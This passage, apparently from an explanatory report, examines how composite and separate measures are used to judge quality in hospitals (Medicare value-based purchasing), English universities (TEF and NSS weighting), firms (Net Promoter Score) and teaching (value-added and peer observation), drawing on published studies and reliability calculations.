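Both get the bonus, and Hillside ranks first. If the rule also required at least 50 on each measure, Hillside would get nothing. With separate ratings, the public would see both of Hillside's scores, 90 and 40, and could decide which matters more.

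Managers will tend to improve whichever measure is cheaper to raise. Suppose one point of satisfaction costs $10,000 and one point of outcomes costs $50,000. A hospital that wants to raise its equally weighted average by 5 points can spend $100,000 on satisfaction or $500,000 on outcomes. Cutting satisfaction's weight to 20 percent brings those costs closer, to $250,000 and $312,500, but satisfaction remains cheaper until its weight falls below one-sixth. If staff can raise the satisfaction score for almost nothing by coaching patients, even a very small weight gives them a reason to do it.

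Minimums prevent this trade but create other problems. A hospital just below the line loses the whole reward, like the saleswoman who averaged 94, and one well above it gains nothing by improving. Chance errors also matter more. If a good hospital has a 90 percent chance of passing each of two tests, and the errors are unrelated, it has only an 81 percent chance of passing both.

### Medicare's formula

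Hospital Value-Based Purchasing is a weighted sum. CMS holds back 2 percent of participating hospitals' base payments and then redistributes the money according to their total scores. Four domains count for 25 percent each:

- patients' experience, from HCAHPS
- clinical outcomes, mainly deaths within 30 days of admission
- safety, mainly infections that patients catch in the hospital
- efficiency, measured by what Medicare spends on a patient from shortly before admission until 30 days after discharge

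On most measures a hospital earns points either for its level or for its improvement, whichever gives more.

In the patient experience domain, 20 of the 100 points depend on the hospital's worst result among the survey's dimensions, so a high score for nursing can't fully make up for a low score for cleanliness. No similar rule applies across domains. A hospital that scores 80 on efficiency and 20 on each of the other three domains gets 35 overall, the same as a hospital that scores 35 on all four.

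Medicare added the spending measure in fiscal year 2015, with a weight of 20 percent. In *Adding a Spending Metric to Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing Program Rewarded Low-Quality Hospitals*, Das, Norton, Miller and colleagues (2016) compared the bonuses of 2,679 hospitals before and after the change. None of the low-quality hospitals received a bonus in 2014, but 17 percent did in 2015. The share of low-spending hospitals with a bonus rose from 38 to 100 percent. All high-quality hospitals received one in both years.

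The change was meant to reward low spending, so some of this is intended. But patients would hardly expect a "value" bonus to reward a hospital for low spending when its care is poor. Das and colleagues recommended a minimum quality score for bonuses. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in 2017. It also criticized CMS's practice of spreading a domain's weight over the others when a hospital has too few cases for a score in that domain. With four equal domains, this would raise efficiency's share of the total score from a quarter to a third.

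Three studies tested whether the program improved care and found little sign that it did. Papanicolas, Figueroa, Orav and Jha (2017) studied HCAHPS scores and gave their result in the title, *Patient Hospital Experience Improved Modestly, but No Evidence Medicare Incentives Promoted Meaningful Gains*. Scores were already rising before the payments began, so a hospital's improvement under the program is poor evidence that the program caused it.

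Figueroa, Tsugawa and colleagues (2016) examined deaths from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia in *Association Between the Value-Based Purchasing Pay for Performance Program and Patient Mortality in US Hospitals*. They used records of about 2.4 million patients from 2008 to 2013 to compare hospitals in the program with exempt hospitals. Mortality had been falling in both groups and fell more slowly in both after the program started. The difference between their trends was small and not statistically significant.

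Ryan, Krinsky, Maurer and Dimick (2017) followed hospitals for longer, up to 2015, in *Changes in Hospital Quality Associated with Hospital Value-Based Purchasing*. They found no significant effect on patient experience, on standard care procedures, or on deaths from heart attack or heart failure. But the death rate from pneumonia fell by about 0.4 percentage points more than in the comparison hospitals. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the program may not have caused it. The comparison hospitals were small rural ones that Medicare pays differently, and their pneumonia care could have been changing for other reasons.

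The payments may have been too small to matter. A hospital gets much of the 2 percent back even with a mediocre score, so it can gain well under 2 percent of its base payments by improving. Hospitals had also been publishing their HCAHPS results since 2008, and publicity may already have produced the easy gains. None of the three studies covers the present weights, but nothing in them suggests that combining satisfaction and mortality in one score improved either.

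### Three survey scores that were really one

England's TEF started with a different kind of composite. In 2017, assessors looked at six core metrics for each university. Three came from the NSS (teaching, assessment and feedback, and academic support), and the others were the dropout rate, the share of graduates in work or further study, and the share in highly skilled work or further study. None of the six measured how much students had learned, although England also funded pilots to measure learning gain directly.

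Each metric had a benchmark, the result expected given the university's mix of students. For the NSS metrics, the revised benchmarks accounted for subject, age, ethnicity, disability, level of study and survey year, which together made 4,752 possible groups of full-time students. A university got a positive flag for a metric if it was clearly above its benchmark and a negative flag if it was clearly below. The flags determined a starting rating of Gold, Silver or Bronze. Assessors then read the university's submission and could change the rating.

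The government reviewed the results in *Teaching Excellence and Student Outcomes Framework* (2017). A statistical analysis found that the NSS metrics had the strongest influence on the final awards. Any two of them correlated at more than 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the two employment metrics. Universities that scored well on teaching nearly always scored well on feedback and support too, so the TEF in effect counted the same opinion three times.

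By a rough calculation, if all the metrics varied equally and the TEF simply added them up, the three NSS metrics together would affect the total 1.6 times as much as the two employment metrics. With the NSS metrics at half weight, they would affect it 0.8 times as much as the employment metrics.

The government halved the weight of the NSS metrics. Among other reasons, it said it wanted to give more recognition to the other metrics and to universities' submissions. Critics had told it that students can't compare universities because most have attended only one, that the NSS is biased against women and ethnic minorities, and that universities could raise their scores by making courses easier. The chair and panel members disagreed with some of this and said all three NSS metrics had given them useful information. Each may have been useful by itself, but once an assessor has seen one, the other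 two add very little.

The new rule appears in the government's summary, *Teaching Excellence Framework* (2017). Each NSS flag now counted 0.5 and every other flag 1. A university started at Gold with positive flags worth at least 2.5, where it had previously needed 3, and no negative ones. It started at Bronze with negative flags worth at least 1.5, previously 2, whatever else it had achieved. Everyone else started at Silver. For a university with only the flags listed, the change worked like this:

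| Flags | Old value | Old start | New value | New start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 positive NSS | 3 | Gold | 1.5 | Silver |
| 2 positive NSS, 1 other positive | 3 | Gold | 2 | Silver |
| 3 positive NSS, 1 other positive | 4 | Gold | 2.5 | Gold |
| 2 negative NSS | 2 | Bronze | 1 | Silver |
| 3 negative NSS | 3 | Bronze | 1.5 | Bronze |

Before the change, high student satisfaction alone could put a university on course for Gold. Afterward, the university also needed a good result on dropout or employment, though low satisfaction alone could still put it on course for Bronze. The government said only that it chose the cutoffs to stay close to the previous year's system, so it may not have intended this difference. The difference is still defensible, because a high NSS score could come from coaching or easy courses, while a university has no motive to lower its own score. But demanding courses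 can also displease students, and the rule did not protect universities that offered them.

The change probably affected Bronze ratings less than the table suggests. Two negative NSS flags no longer meant Bronze, but with correlations above 0.95, a university with two would often have the third as well.

Gwen van der Velden, a specialist in university education, objected to the change on other grounds. In *Halving the NSS diminishes the student voice in TEF*, she asked what would replace the weight taken from the survey. The government was adding data on graduates' salaries and grade inflation, and she thought some of the new measures were merely statistics about institutions, further from students' learning than the survey was.

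The grade inflation measure has one advantage that she doesn't mention. Each university had to report what share of its degrees were firsts, and what share were in each other class, 1, 2, 3 and 10 years earlier, so a university that tried to please students with generous marks would produce figures that counted against it. A second measure is most useful when the easiest way to raise the first worsens the second. Employment figures don't work this way, since easier marking might even help graduates find jobs. The government told assessors to treat rising grades as a sign of falling rigor, but never to treat a large share of firsts as a sign of good teaching. However, the measure did not affect the starting point, so its influence depended on the assessors.

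The same review added two protections for disadvantaged students. Universities in the top tenth on a metric could now get credit even without a positive flag, unless they were clearly below benchmark for a disadvantaged group. The official responsible for fair access could also report a university that had admitted fewer disadvantaged students since its last assessment, and a university that had done so deliberately to improve its metrics could be disqualified.

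The government showed convincingly that the NSS had too much influence for the number of separate things it measured. But the government had no evidence that reducing the survey's weight would improve teaching, and the TEF has since changed too much for anyone to isolate the effect.

### Two ratings in place of one

In 2025, the Office for Students proposed a new version of the TEF that would rate each university on student experience and student outcomes, and use the lower rating as the overall one. A university with Gold for experience and Bronze for outcomes would have received Bronze overall, so high student satisfaction could not have made up for a high dropout rate.

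In June 2026 the regulator dropped the overall rating and kept the other two. Some respondents to its consultation valued the simplicity of a single rating, but more opposed it, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS green-lights three-year student caps for TEF poor performers* (2026). Opponents pointed out that Ofsted, which inspects England's schools, had recently moved away from one-word judgments. QAA (2026), a charity that reviews university quality, welcomed the decision. But MillionPlus, a group of newer universities, said universities would now be judged on "partial data rather than a rounded view of quality" (Times Higher Education, *Revised TEF ‘unfairly penalises smaller institutions’*, 2026).

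Separate ratings are useful only if they can differ. In FE News' *From Here to Maturity*, a college leader complains that the areas graded under Ofsted's new system are so closely related that almost every report shows clusters of the same color. The TEF's three NSS metrics had the same problem. Its two new ratings should have less of it because they draw on different evidence. For experience, assessors will use a wider set of NSS indicators and written submissions from the university and its students. For outcomes, they will first check whether enough students stay on and complete their courses, then consider graduates' jobs, their salaries and whether they say they use what they learned.

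The first of those checks is a minimum, and the second is closer to a composite judgment. McVitty explains in *First round of consultation on future TEF sees movement on the implications* that a university below the minimum can still point to steps that have demonstrably improved its results. The regulator also plans to treat a very low or rapidly falling NSS score as a warning sign between assessments, though not to act on any figure alone.

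As of June, the lower of the two published ratings was the one that counted when money was at stake. A Bronze university would wait three years for its next assessment, so the limit on growth in its student numbers could last for at least three rounds of recruitment. Times Higher Education reported in *Student number limits for bronze providers under TEF changes* that the regulator had argued Bronze universities had little incentive to improve under the old system.

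*OfS begins second round of consultation on future TEF quality assessments* (McVitty, 2026) describes the detailed proposals, which followed in October 2026. A university rated Bronze for both experience and outcomes could not grow, but one rated Bronze for only one of them and Silver or Gold for the other would face no restriction. A university rated Requires improvement would have to cut its student numbers by 10 percent a year, though the regulator is asking whether to decide this case by case. If the cut applies to all students, a university with 10,000 would have 8,100 after two years, when its next assessment would be due.

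The exemption for mixed ratings lets a better rating for experience or outcomes make up for a Bronze in the other, which the lower-of-two rule would have prevented. A university with Bronze for both that wants to grow can lift the limit by earning Silver for either. It can earn Silver for outcomes by getting more students through their degrees and into good jobs, which may take years, or Silver for experience, partly by raising its NSS scores. Some universities will respond by teaching better, and others may find it easier to remind students how much the survey matters. Written evidence and assessors' judgment should limit how much a university can gain from higher NSS scores alone, but it is hard to predict by how much.

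There is a case for the exemption, because Bronze will now mean that a university meets the minimum requirements. A university with Bronze and Silver isn't failing at anything, so stopping its growth would be harsh. McVitty also sees a tension in trying to improve universities by withholding money they could spend on improvement. The boundary below Bronze is the most important one to keep. If the lower of a university's two ratings still decides whether it falls below that boundary, as it did in June, Gold for experience would not make up for outcomes that require improvement.

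The October plans would also make the TEF voluntary. According to the Office for Students' *OfS seeks views on how the revised Teaching Excellence Framework would work* (2026), universities that stay out would be rated only satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and those rated unsatisfactory would face recruitment limits. McVitty reports that a satisfactory rating would be equivalent to Bronze and carry the same limit on growth.

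A university that expects Silver for at least one rating therefore has good reason to enter, because it could grow and might qualify for higher fees or extra funding. One that expects Bronze for both has little to gain, and "satisfactory" looks better than "Bronze" in a prospectus. If such universities stay out, applicants will lose the separate ratings for the universities where they might most want them. In June, the regulator had promised to show this information for every registered institution with enough data. The consultation closes on 28 January 2027 and the first assessments are due in 2027–28, so there is no evidence yet on how universities will respond.

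### Pairing a survey with the accounts

Firms can take their second measure from their own sales records. The consultant Fred Reichheld introduced the Net Promoter Score in 2003. It asks customers how likely they are to recommend a company, from 0 to 10, and subtracts the percentage who answer 6 or less from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. The score became a common target for staff, and as with other satisfaction scores, they begged customers for high ratings and coached them on their answers. To remedy this, *Net Promoter 3.0* (Reichheld, Darnell and Burns, 2021) proposed that companies report the score together with "earned growth", a figure based on revenue that accountants could audit.

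Earned growth counts sales to returning customers and to new customers who came by referral. As a share of last year's revenue,

earned growth = revenue from returning customers + revenue from referred new customers − 100%

Suppose a company took in $100 million last year. This year the same customers spend $95 million, new customers referred by friends spend $8 million, and new customers drawn by advertising spend $12 million. Total revenue has grown by 15 percent, but earned growth, which leaves out the advertising customers, is 3 percent (95 + 8 − 100 = 3, on a base of 100). If the company's survey scores had also risen sharply, a manager would have reason to question how staff obtained them.

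A measure based on repeat business and referrals is better protected against coaching than a survey, because pleading for a 10 doesn't make the customer come back. The referral part is weaker, because a company usually has to ask new customers why they came, and staff who record the answers could favor "a friend told me". Customers may also return because leaving is difficult, as it can be with a bank, and in that case high retention is weak evidence of satisfaction.

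Reichheld and his colleagues support the idea with examples of successful companies, not with a comparison between firms that adopted it and similar firms that didn't. Reichheld admired First Republic, a Californian bank, for growing through loyal customers and their referrals. The bank collapsed in 2023 after depositors, many of whom held more than the government insured, withdrew their money in a panic. Rising interest rates had also sharply reduced the value of its loans and investments. Its customers may have been sincerely happy with the service, but neither their recommendations nor their repeat business measured these risks.

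## Can measured learning replace student approval?

A university that wants to know how much its students have learned, which none of the TEF's original metrics measured, can test them and compare how far each instructor's students have progressed. The usual method is value-added, an estimate of how much a teacher or institution raised tested learning beyond what students' backgrounds predict. In its simplest form

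teacher's value-added = average of (actual score − predicted score) over all her students

Value-added resembles the adjusted gain for hip replacements. Suppose Ortiz's calculus students average 74 on the final exam and Palmer's average 70. Ortiz's students arrived with better grades in school mathematics, so the model predicts 75 for them and 68 for Palmer's. Subtracting the predicted average from the actual one gives Ortiz a value-added of −1 and Palmer +2.

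### What a fair comparison needs

The prediction can use only what the university has recorded. If hard-working students seek out Palmer, and nobody records how hard they work, she gets the credit for their effort. Assigning students to instructors at random removes this problem, apart from chance differences between classes.

The students also have to take the same exam, and their instructor should neither write nor grade it. An instructor who writes the exam can teach exactly what she plans to ask, and one who grades it can be generous. Results in later courses are an even better measure, because other people teach and examine those courses, and answers memorized for one exam won't help much in the next course.

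Few universities meet these conditions, because students usually choose their courses and instructors usually set their own exams. The best evidence comes from two institutions that came close to meeting them.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter*, used the records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, where the registrar randomly assigns students to sections of compulsory courses. All calculus sections follow the same syllabus and take the same exam. The professors divide the grading by question, so the same professor marks a given question for every student. Even humanities majors must then take more mathematics and several engineering courses, so students can't avoid later tests by dropping the subject.

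Professors differed slightly in how much they raised results. Students whose professor was one standard deviation better than average scored 0.05 standard deviations higher in calculus, or about 0.6 percent of the points in the course. Calculus professors' effects on results in later courses were about as large, but Carrell and West found that professors who ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings.

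Students gave better ratings to professors who raised calculus scores (a rank correlation of +0.36) and worse ratings to those who raised later scores (−0.31). The professor who ranked last for later scores ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for calculus scores.

Rank and experience had opposite effects on the two measures. Associate and full professors scored about 0.7 standard deviations below lecturers on value-added in calculus, but about 0.7 above them on value-added in later courses. The instructors graded jointly, so tougher grading can't explain this. But they all saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suspect that the less experienced ones stuck closely to the tested material while the others taught the subject more broadly.

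The claim that good calculus results came at the expense of later learning is less secure than the correlation of −0.68 suggests. That figure compares rankings of estimated effects. The statistical model also estimated directly how the two effects vary together, and those estimates imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which was not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that a professor's success in raising calculus scores was a poor guide to whether her students learned anything lasting, even though such scores seem much more objective than student opinion.

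### Economics and management at Bocconi

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi, a private university in Milan. They followed the students who entered in 1998, whom the university randomly assigned to classes for each compulsory course. All classes in a course followed the same syllabus and took an exam written by the course coordinator. Teachers graded their own students' papers, so a lenient grader could make her own course look successful. Braga and colleagues therefore judged each teacher by her students' grades in other compulsory courses, most of them later ones, graded by other people.

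On average, the gap between the best and worst teacher of a course was 0.23 standard deviations in those grades, about 3 percent of the average grade. Braga and colleagues estimated that the gap was worth 14 euros a month in starting pay, based on the relationship between graduates' grades and wages. Some of the gap must be luck, since classes with equally good teachers would not get identical results.

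Students' ratings again pointed the wrong way:

| | Air Force Academy | Bocconi |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in later grades with a teacher one standard deviation (SD) better at raising them | 0.05 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Ratings and results in the same course | Rank correlation of +0.36 | Ratings 0.24 SD higher per SD of effectiveness |
| Ratings and results in later courses | Rank correlation of −0.31 | Ratings about 0.5 SD lower per SD of effectiveness |

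At Bocconi, an otherwise average teacher who was one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses would fall to the 31st percentile in ratings. Teachers who raised grades more in their own courses also tended to raise later grades less, and this relationship was statistically significant.

Braga and colleagues argue that good teachers got low ratings because they made students work hard, which students dislike, especially those who find the subject difficult. If so, ratings should be more accurate in classes with many able students, and the study found that they were. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, though the questionnaire asked about the whole course.

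Another explanation is that students who had a bad teacher worked harder afterward to catch up, which would make the bad teacher look effective. Braga and colleagues adjusted their estimates for students' earlier grades, and the results barely changed. This answers only part of the objection, because the university had no direct record of how hard students worked.

### Ratings and exam results across many courses

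These are two unusual institutions, and older evidence was more favorable to student ratings. The 41 studies of common exams that Marsh and Roche relied on found an average correlation of 0.45 between ratings and exam results. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) re-examined such studies in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* and concluded that students do not learn more from professors with higher ratings. They attributed the earlier average largely to small studies and selective publication, and estimated that ratings explain at most 1 percent of the variation in learning, a correlation of at most 0.1.

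Small studies can mislead because their results vary so much. In a course with ten sections, correlations vary by chance around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.33. If the true correlation is zero and journals mostly publish positive correlations, the published average will be well above zero.

If the correlation between ratings and teaching effectiveness is 0.1 rather than 0.45, the share of instructors in the bottom fifth on ratings who are better than the median teacher rises from about 25 percent to about 44 percent. A promotion committee that used low ratings to identify below-median teachers would then do only slightly better than chance.

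An experiment at Harvard shows that students can misjudge their learning. The physicist Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, who reported the results in 2019, randomly divided students in an introductory physics course into two groups. One group heard a polished lecture while the other learned the same material by solving problems together, and the groups swapped methods for the next topic. Students scored almost half a standard deviation higher on a test after the problem-solving class, but they felt they had learned less. Each comparison covered a single class session, so the experiment is better evidence about students' impressions than about learning over a whole course.

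### How many students would a fair score need?

A university that judged instructors by measured learning would struggle to get reliable scores, because one instructor's effect is small compared with the differences between students.

Take the Air Force Academy's figures. Professors' true effects on calculus results have a variance of 0.0028. Assume that individual students' results scatter around their predicted scores with a standard deviation of 0.8, which is a variance of 0.64. By the formula for hospital scores, a professor's value-added from one section of 20 students would have a reliability of

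0.0028 / (0.0028 + 0.64/20) = 0.08

With only one section per professor, more than 90 percent of the measured differences between professors would be noise. Professors in the study taught nearly seven sections each on average, which raises the reliability to about 0.37. Even with random assignment and a common exam, as at this institution, a professor would have to teach more than 900 students, or about 46 sections, to reach 0.80, the standard CMS sets for hospitals.

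Researchers can still learn a lot from such data because they look for patterns across many professors, but a dean deciding about one professor can't do that.

### England's search for a measure of learning

In 2015 the Higher Education Funding Council for England, a predecessor of the Office for Students, awarded over £4 million to 13 pilot projects to look for measures of learning that ordinary universities could use. The projects involved more than 70 universities and colleges and tried nearly 30 ways of measuring "learning gain", broadly the change in students' knowledge, skills and readiness for work. Kandiko Howson's *Final Evaluation of the Office for Students Learning Gain Pilot Projects* (2019) concluded that no single measure could accurately compare learning across subjects and types of university.

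Standardized tests were the closest equivalent to the common exam in the studies above. Birmingham City University and the University of Reading used the Collegiate Learning Assessment, a timed online test of critical thinking from the United States, but few students took part. At Reading, scores were related to students' backgrounds and earlier attainment. At Birmingham City, there was concern that scores depended on how involved staff were in the project. Kandiko Howson judged that such tests were neither robust nor good value as a national measure.

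Other projects used grades that universities already had. Grades were the most efficient way to see what students had learned in their own courses, but a poor way to compare courses, because trends in grades reflected marking practices in each subject and university. A national measure based on grades would therefore have rewarded grade inflation.

The University of East Anglia tested students on the central ideas of particular subjects, and the instructors found the results directly useful for improving their teaching. But such tests cannot compare students' progress in different subjects, such as chemistry and history. Several projects used questionnaires that worked across many subjects, but nobody could say how the results would help improve teaching.

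Kandiko Howson recommended surveys for measuring soft skills such as confidence and resilience. Surveys may be the only practical way to measure these skills on a large scale, but they mostly ask students to judge their own progress, which the physics students at Harvard did badly.

The program did produce one measure that spread. By 2019, many universities had added four questions about career plans to their enrollment forms. This succeeded because students answered the questions as part of enrolling. However, the answers measure how well students have prepared for work, not what their courses have taught them.

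### Why so few students took part

In *Evaluation of the National Mixed Methods Learning Gain Project*, Jones-Devitt, Pickering and colleagues (2019) interviewed staff at nine of the ten institutions involved in a national questionnaire from the same program. Several reported response rates of 1 to 2 percent, despite a prize draw and, at some, gift vouchers, free drinks and mugs.

As with the hip questionnaires, only people who respond more than once count. If 2 percent of a university's 5,000 eligible students respond and half of them respond again a year later, the university has usable results for only 50 students, spread over dozens of courses.

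Privacy rules made matters worse because universities could not see who had taken part, so they couldn't send reminders to the right students or help anyone worried by their results. Staff did not have full access to the questionnaire they were supposed to promote, and they complained that it was long, complicated and remote from students' subjects. After interim findings in March 2018, the Office for Students dropped the questionnaire and paid for focus groups instead. Most of the students in them knew little or nothing about the term "learning gain".

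The pilots also had little time. All 13 lasted one to three years, while Kandiko Howson estimates that following students through a degree can take five years, including preparation and analysis. Some projects ended before they could compare their new measures with students' grades.

Better administration would have helped, but students would still have had little reason to try hard on a test that counted for nothing, so a low score might only mean that they were bored. Students at the Air Force Academy took the calculus exam seriously because it counted toward their grades. Making the test count would solve that problem, but instructors would then have a reason to teach to it, because the results would affect students' grades and the university's reputation.

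The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had already tried an international version. Its feasibility study, AHELO, tested about 23,000 students at 248 institutions in 17 countries in the years up to 2012. Some took a test of general skills based partly on an earlier version of the American test used in the English pilots. Others took tests in economics or engineering. The study showed that universities in many countries could give the same test. But it tested students only near the end of their degrees, so a university that admitted excellent students could do well without teaching them much. Too few governments supported a full-scale version, and the OECD never ran one.

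### Value-added in American schools

Unlike universities, American schools already had annual state test results in reading and mathematics for nearly all pupils in grades 3 to 8, so states could compare each pupil's score with earlier ones. From 2009, the federal government used grants and exemptions from federal rules to encourage states to judge teachers partly by their pupils' progress. More than 40 states changed how they evaluated teachers, usually combining test results with classroom observation.

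There was good evidence that value-added measured real differences between teachers. In 2014 the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff published a study of about 2.5 million children in a large city, using school records linked to tax data. When a teacher with high value-added moved into a grade, pupils' scores there rose by about as much as the estimates predicted. One year with a teacher whose value-added was one standard deviation higher also raised pupils' earnings at age 28 by about 1.3 percent. But most of these pupils were in school before districts used value-added to judge teachers, so the study can't show how accurate the measure remains once teachers' jobs depend on it.

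Value-added models can also credit teachers with effects they didn't have, because principals and parents don't assign pupils at random. The economist Jesse Rothstein, cited by Carrell and West, used the models to estimate fifth-grade teachers' "effects" on their pupils' fourth-grade scores and found large ones. A teacher can't affect results from the year before, so the models must have been picking up differences between the pupils. Carrell and West ran the same check on second-course professors at the Air Force Academy and found no such effect. Other research suggests that taking pupils' previous scores into account removes most of the bias from non-random assignment.

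Scores for individual teachers were unstable, as expected with small classes. School studies typically find that a teacher one standard deviation better raises pupils' scores by about 0.1 standard deviations. If a class has 25 pupils and their individual results vary by 0.6 standard deviations around the prediction, reliability is about 0.41, and a teacher's scores in two successive years would correlate at about that level. Daniel McCaffrey and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary teachers in Florida in 2009. With a correlation of 0.41, only about four in ten of the teachers in the bottom fifth one year would be there again the next. Averaging scores over several years makes them more stable but delays decisions about new teachers.

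Much of what pupils gain on tests also fades. In one study that Carrell and West cite, 20 percent of a teacher's effect remained a year later. In another, about half of the effect on mathematics remained after one year and none after two. Ordinary forgetting explains some of this loss, and teaching to the test may explain more of it.

Some teachers raised test scores by cheating. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's test records for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. In 2003 they estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. States had not yet begun to rate individual teachers by value-added, and the pressure to raise scores fell mainly on schools and pupils.

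### Did pupils learn more?

The best national evidence is a 2021 study by Joshua Bleiberg, Matthew Kraft and colleagues, which compared states that introduced the new evaluations early with states that introduced them later. On average, the reforms had no detectable effect on pupils' test scores, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.015 standard deviations. The reforms didn't noticeably improve high school graduation or college enrollment either.

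Washington, DC, did better with a tougher system. Its schools dismissed teachers with very low ratings, gave those just above that level a year to improve, and paid large bonuses and raises to the highest-rated. In 2015 Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers just below and just above the threshold for a warning. Warned teachers were more likely to leave, and those who stayed improved their ratings, although their jobs depended on those ratings. Melinda Adnot and colleagues later found that when low-rated teachers left, their replacements raised mathematics scores by about 0.2 standard deviations.

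Washington's ratings relied heavily on classroom observation, and most of its teachers had no value-added score because their pupils didn't take the relevant tests. Its success therefore supports acting on a broad evaluation more than it supports value-added alone. In most states, principals kept rating nearly all teachers as effective, so few faced consequences. The national result is evidence against the reforms as states carried them out, but weaker evidence about what value-added could do if schools acted on it.

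## Are colleagues and experts better judges of teaching?

A university that distrusts student ratings and can't measure learning reliably can ask other academics, who know the subject and have no grade at stake, to judge a course. In 2018, an arbitrator ruled against Ryerson University in Toronto over its use of student ratings and favored this approach, using teaching dossiers and classroom visits by peers.

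### What a colleague can see

Suppose a statistics lecturer tells her class that a p-value of 0.03 means a drug has a 97 percent chance of working. The explanation is wrong, but it is clear and easy to remember, so students may rate it highly. A statistician observing the class would notice the mistake.

In the simplest form of peer review, a colleague sits in on one class and writes a letter about it. The reviewer is free to look for almost anything. The University of Oregon's *How Well Is Peer Review Working in Your Unit?* (2019), a guide for departments, asks reviewers whether they catch themselves counting "um"s or students who are shopping online.

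A protocol lists what the observer should look for. With some protocols, the observer scores several features, such as how the instructor leads discussion. With others, the observer only records events. With COPUS, which is suggested for science courses in the Oregon guide, the observer notes every two minutes what the instructor and students are doing. Its developers reported in 2013 that faculty could do this reliably after 90 minutes of training. But a record that students worked in groups for 20 minutes doesn't show whether the problems were worth solving.

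Colleagues can also review the syllabus, the exams and a sample of graded work. This is the best way to catch the lecturer who drops the hardest third of her course, because a reviewer can compare her syllabus with last year's, whereas someone visiting a single class would see nothing wrong. Graded work shows what she accepts as an A. But some checks have little to do with rigor. Reviewers using one form from the Teaching Quality Framework, a reform project at the University of Colorado Boulder, check whether the syllabus includes the university's required statements on disability, religious holidays and other matters.

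For a teaching portfolio, the instructor assembles a teaching statement, course materials, student work and colleagues' reports, and a committee reads the file. A portfolio covers more of the course than a visit can, but the instructor usually chooses what goes in and can create material just for the evaluation. Engaged Learning Collective's *A practical guide to modern teaching evaluation*, based on interviews with more than 20 reforming institutions in late 2025, gives the example of a detailed grading rubric. Portfolios can also grow so long that one institution had to cap them at 100 pages.

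### How many visits does a fair score need?

Centra (1974), in *Colleagues as Raters of Classroom Instruction*, had three colleagues visit each of 54 teachers twice. The university was new, so teachers' reputations were less likely to influence the ratings. Each colleague gave a teacher fairly similar ratings on both visits, but the three colleagues didn't agree much with one another. Herbert Marsh, whose later work with Roche defended student ratings, put the average correlation between colleagues' ratings at 0.26.

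The usual remedy is to average several judgments. If one visit has reliability r, the reliability of n independent visits is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the formula used earlier for hospital surveys, rewritten to start from the reliability of a single judgment. If one visit has a reliability of 0.35, four visits give 4(0.35)/(1 + 3(0.35)), or about 0.68. The gains look like this:

| One visit | Two visits | Four visits | Eight visits |
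|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The 0.51 in the last row comes from the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, a Gates Foundation-funded study of about 3,000 American schoolteachers who volunteered to take part. For the project, Ho and Kane (*The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, 2013) had 129 administrators and teachers from a Florida district score videos of lessons by 67 colleagues. According to the MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013), a score from one lesson by one of the teacher's own administrators had a reliability of 0.51. Adding a second lesson scored by the same administrator raised the reliability only to 0.58, while adding one scored by a different administrator raised it to 0.67, almost exactly what the formula predicts.

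The formula fails for the first pair because the two visits aren't independent. An administrator who is strict or dislikes a teacher's manner will tend to score both lessons lower. These figures imply that about half of the error in a single visit comes from the observer and half from the particular lesson. An administrator who watched every lesson of the year would therefore reach a reliability of only about 0.67, no better than two administrators who watched one lesson each.

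Short visits can also make better use of limited observation time. A score based on the first 15 minutes was about 60 percent as reliable as one based on a full lesson, and took a third of the time. If one full visit has a reliability of 0.51, three short visits by different people would reach about 0.57. But observers often see too little in 15 minutes to score some aspects of teaching, so the MET project recommended at least one or two full visits as well.

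How a school assigns observers also matters. If a strict colleague reviews half of a department and a lenient one reviews the other half, the difference in strictness looks like a difference between the instructors. If both review everyone, their strictness or leniency affects all instructors equally. *The reliability of classroom observations and student surveys in non-research settings* (2025), a study in Argentina, found that the reliability of observations by practitioners ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, depending mostly on how raters were assigned to teachers.

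Faculty Focus' *Guidelines for Effective Classroom Observations* repeats the advice of Nancy Chism, who wrote a standard handbook on peer review, that faculty need training as observers, but training may not bring their ratings closer together. In *Observer ratings of instructional quality* (Praetorius, Lenske and Helmke, 2012), 12 trained raters judged 57 filmed lesson sequences. Differences in teaching quality accounted for 16 to 44 percent of the variation in ratings, and rater bias for 12 to 40 percent. The trained raters paid more attention to what researchers consider essential than 390 untrained raters did, but their ratings were no more reliable. This is a weak test of training, because only three of the sequences were judged by both groups.

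### Do observers recognize teachers whose students learn more?

The MET project also tested whether its measures identified effective teachers. For a year, it scored teachers on a combination of observations, pupil surveys and test gains. The next year, researchers randomly assigned classes among teachers of the same grade and subject in the same school. Teachers with higher combined scores raised test results more, and on average by about as much as predicted.

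Observations contributed little to that success. Even when two trained observers each scored two full lessons, the observation scores correlated at only 0.14 with teachers' effects on state tests and 0.25 with their effects on harder tests of reasoning and writing. In middle school English, the combined measures reached 0.43 to 0.69 on the state tests but only 0.29 to 0.34 on the harder ones, so observation came much closer to the combined measures on the harder tests.

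At either correlation, observers would still misjudge many individual teachers. If scores follow bell curves and teachers are judged by how much their students learn, about 42 percent of the teachers in the bottom fifth on observations would be better than the median teacher at a correlation of 0.14, and about 36 percent at 0.25. For university student ratings, Uttl and colleagues' estimate of at most 0.1 implies that this share would be at least about 44 percent.

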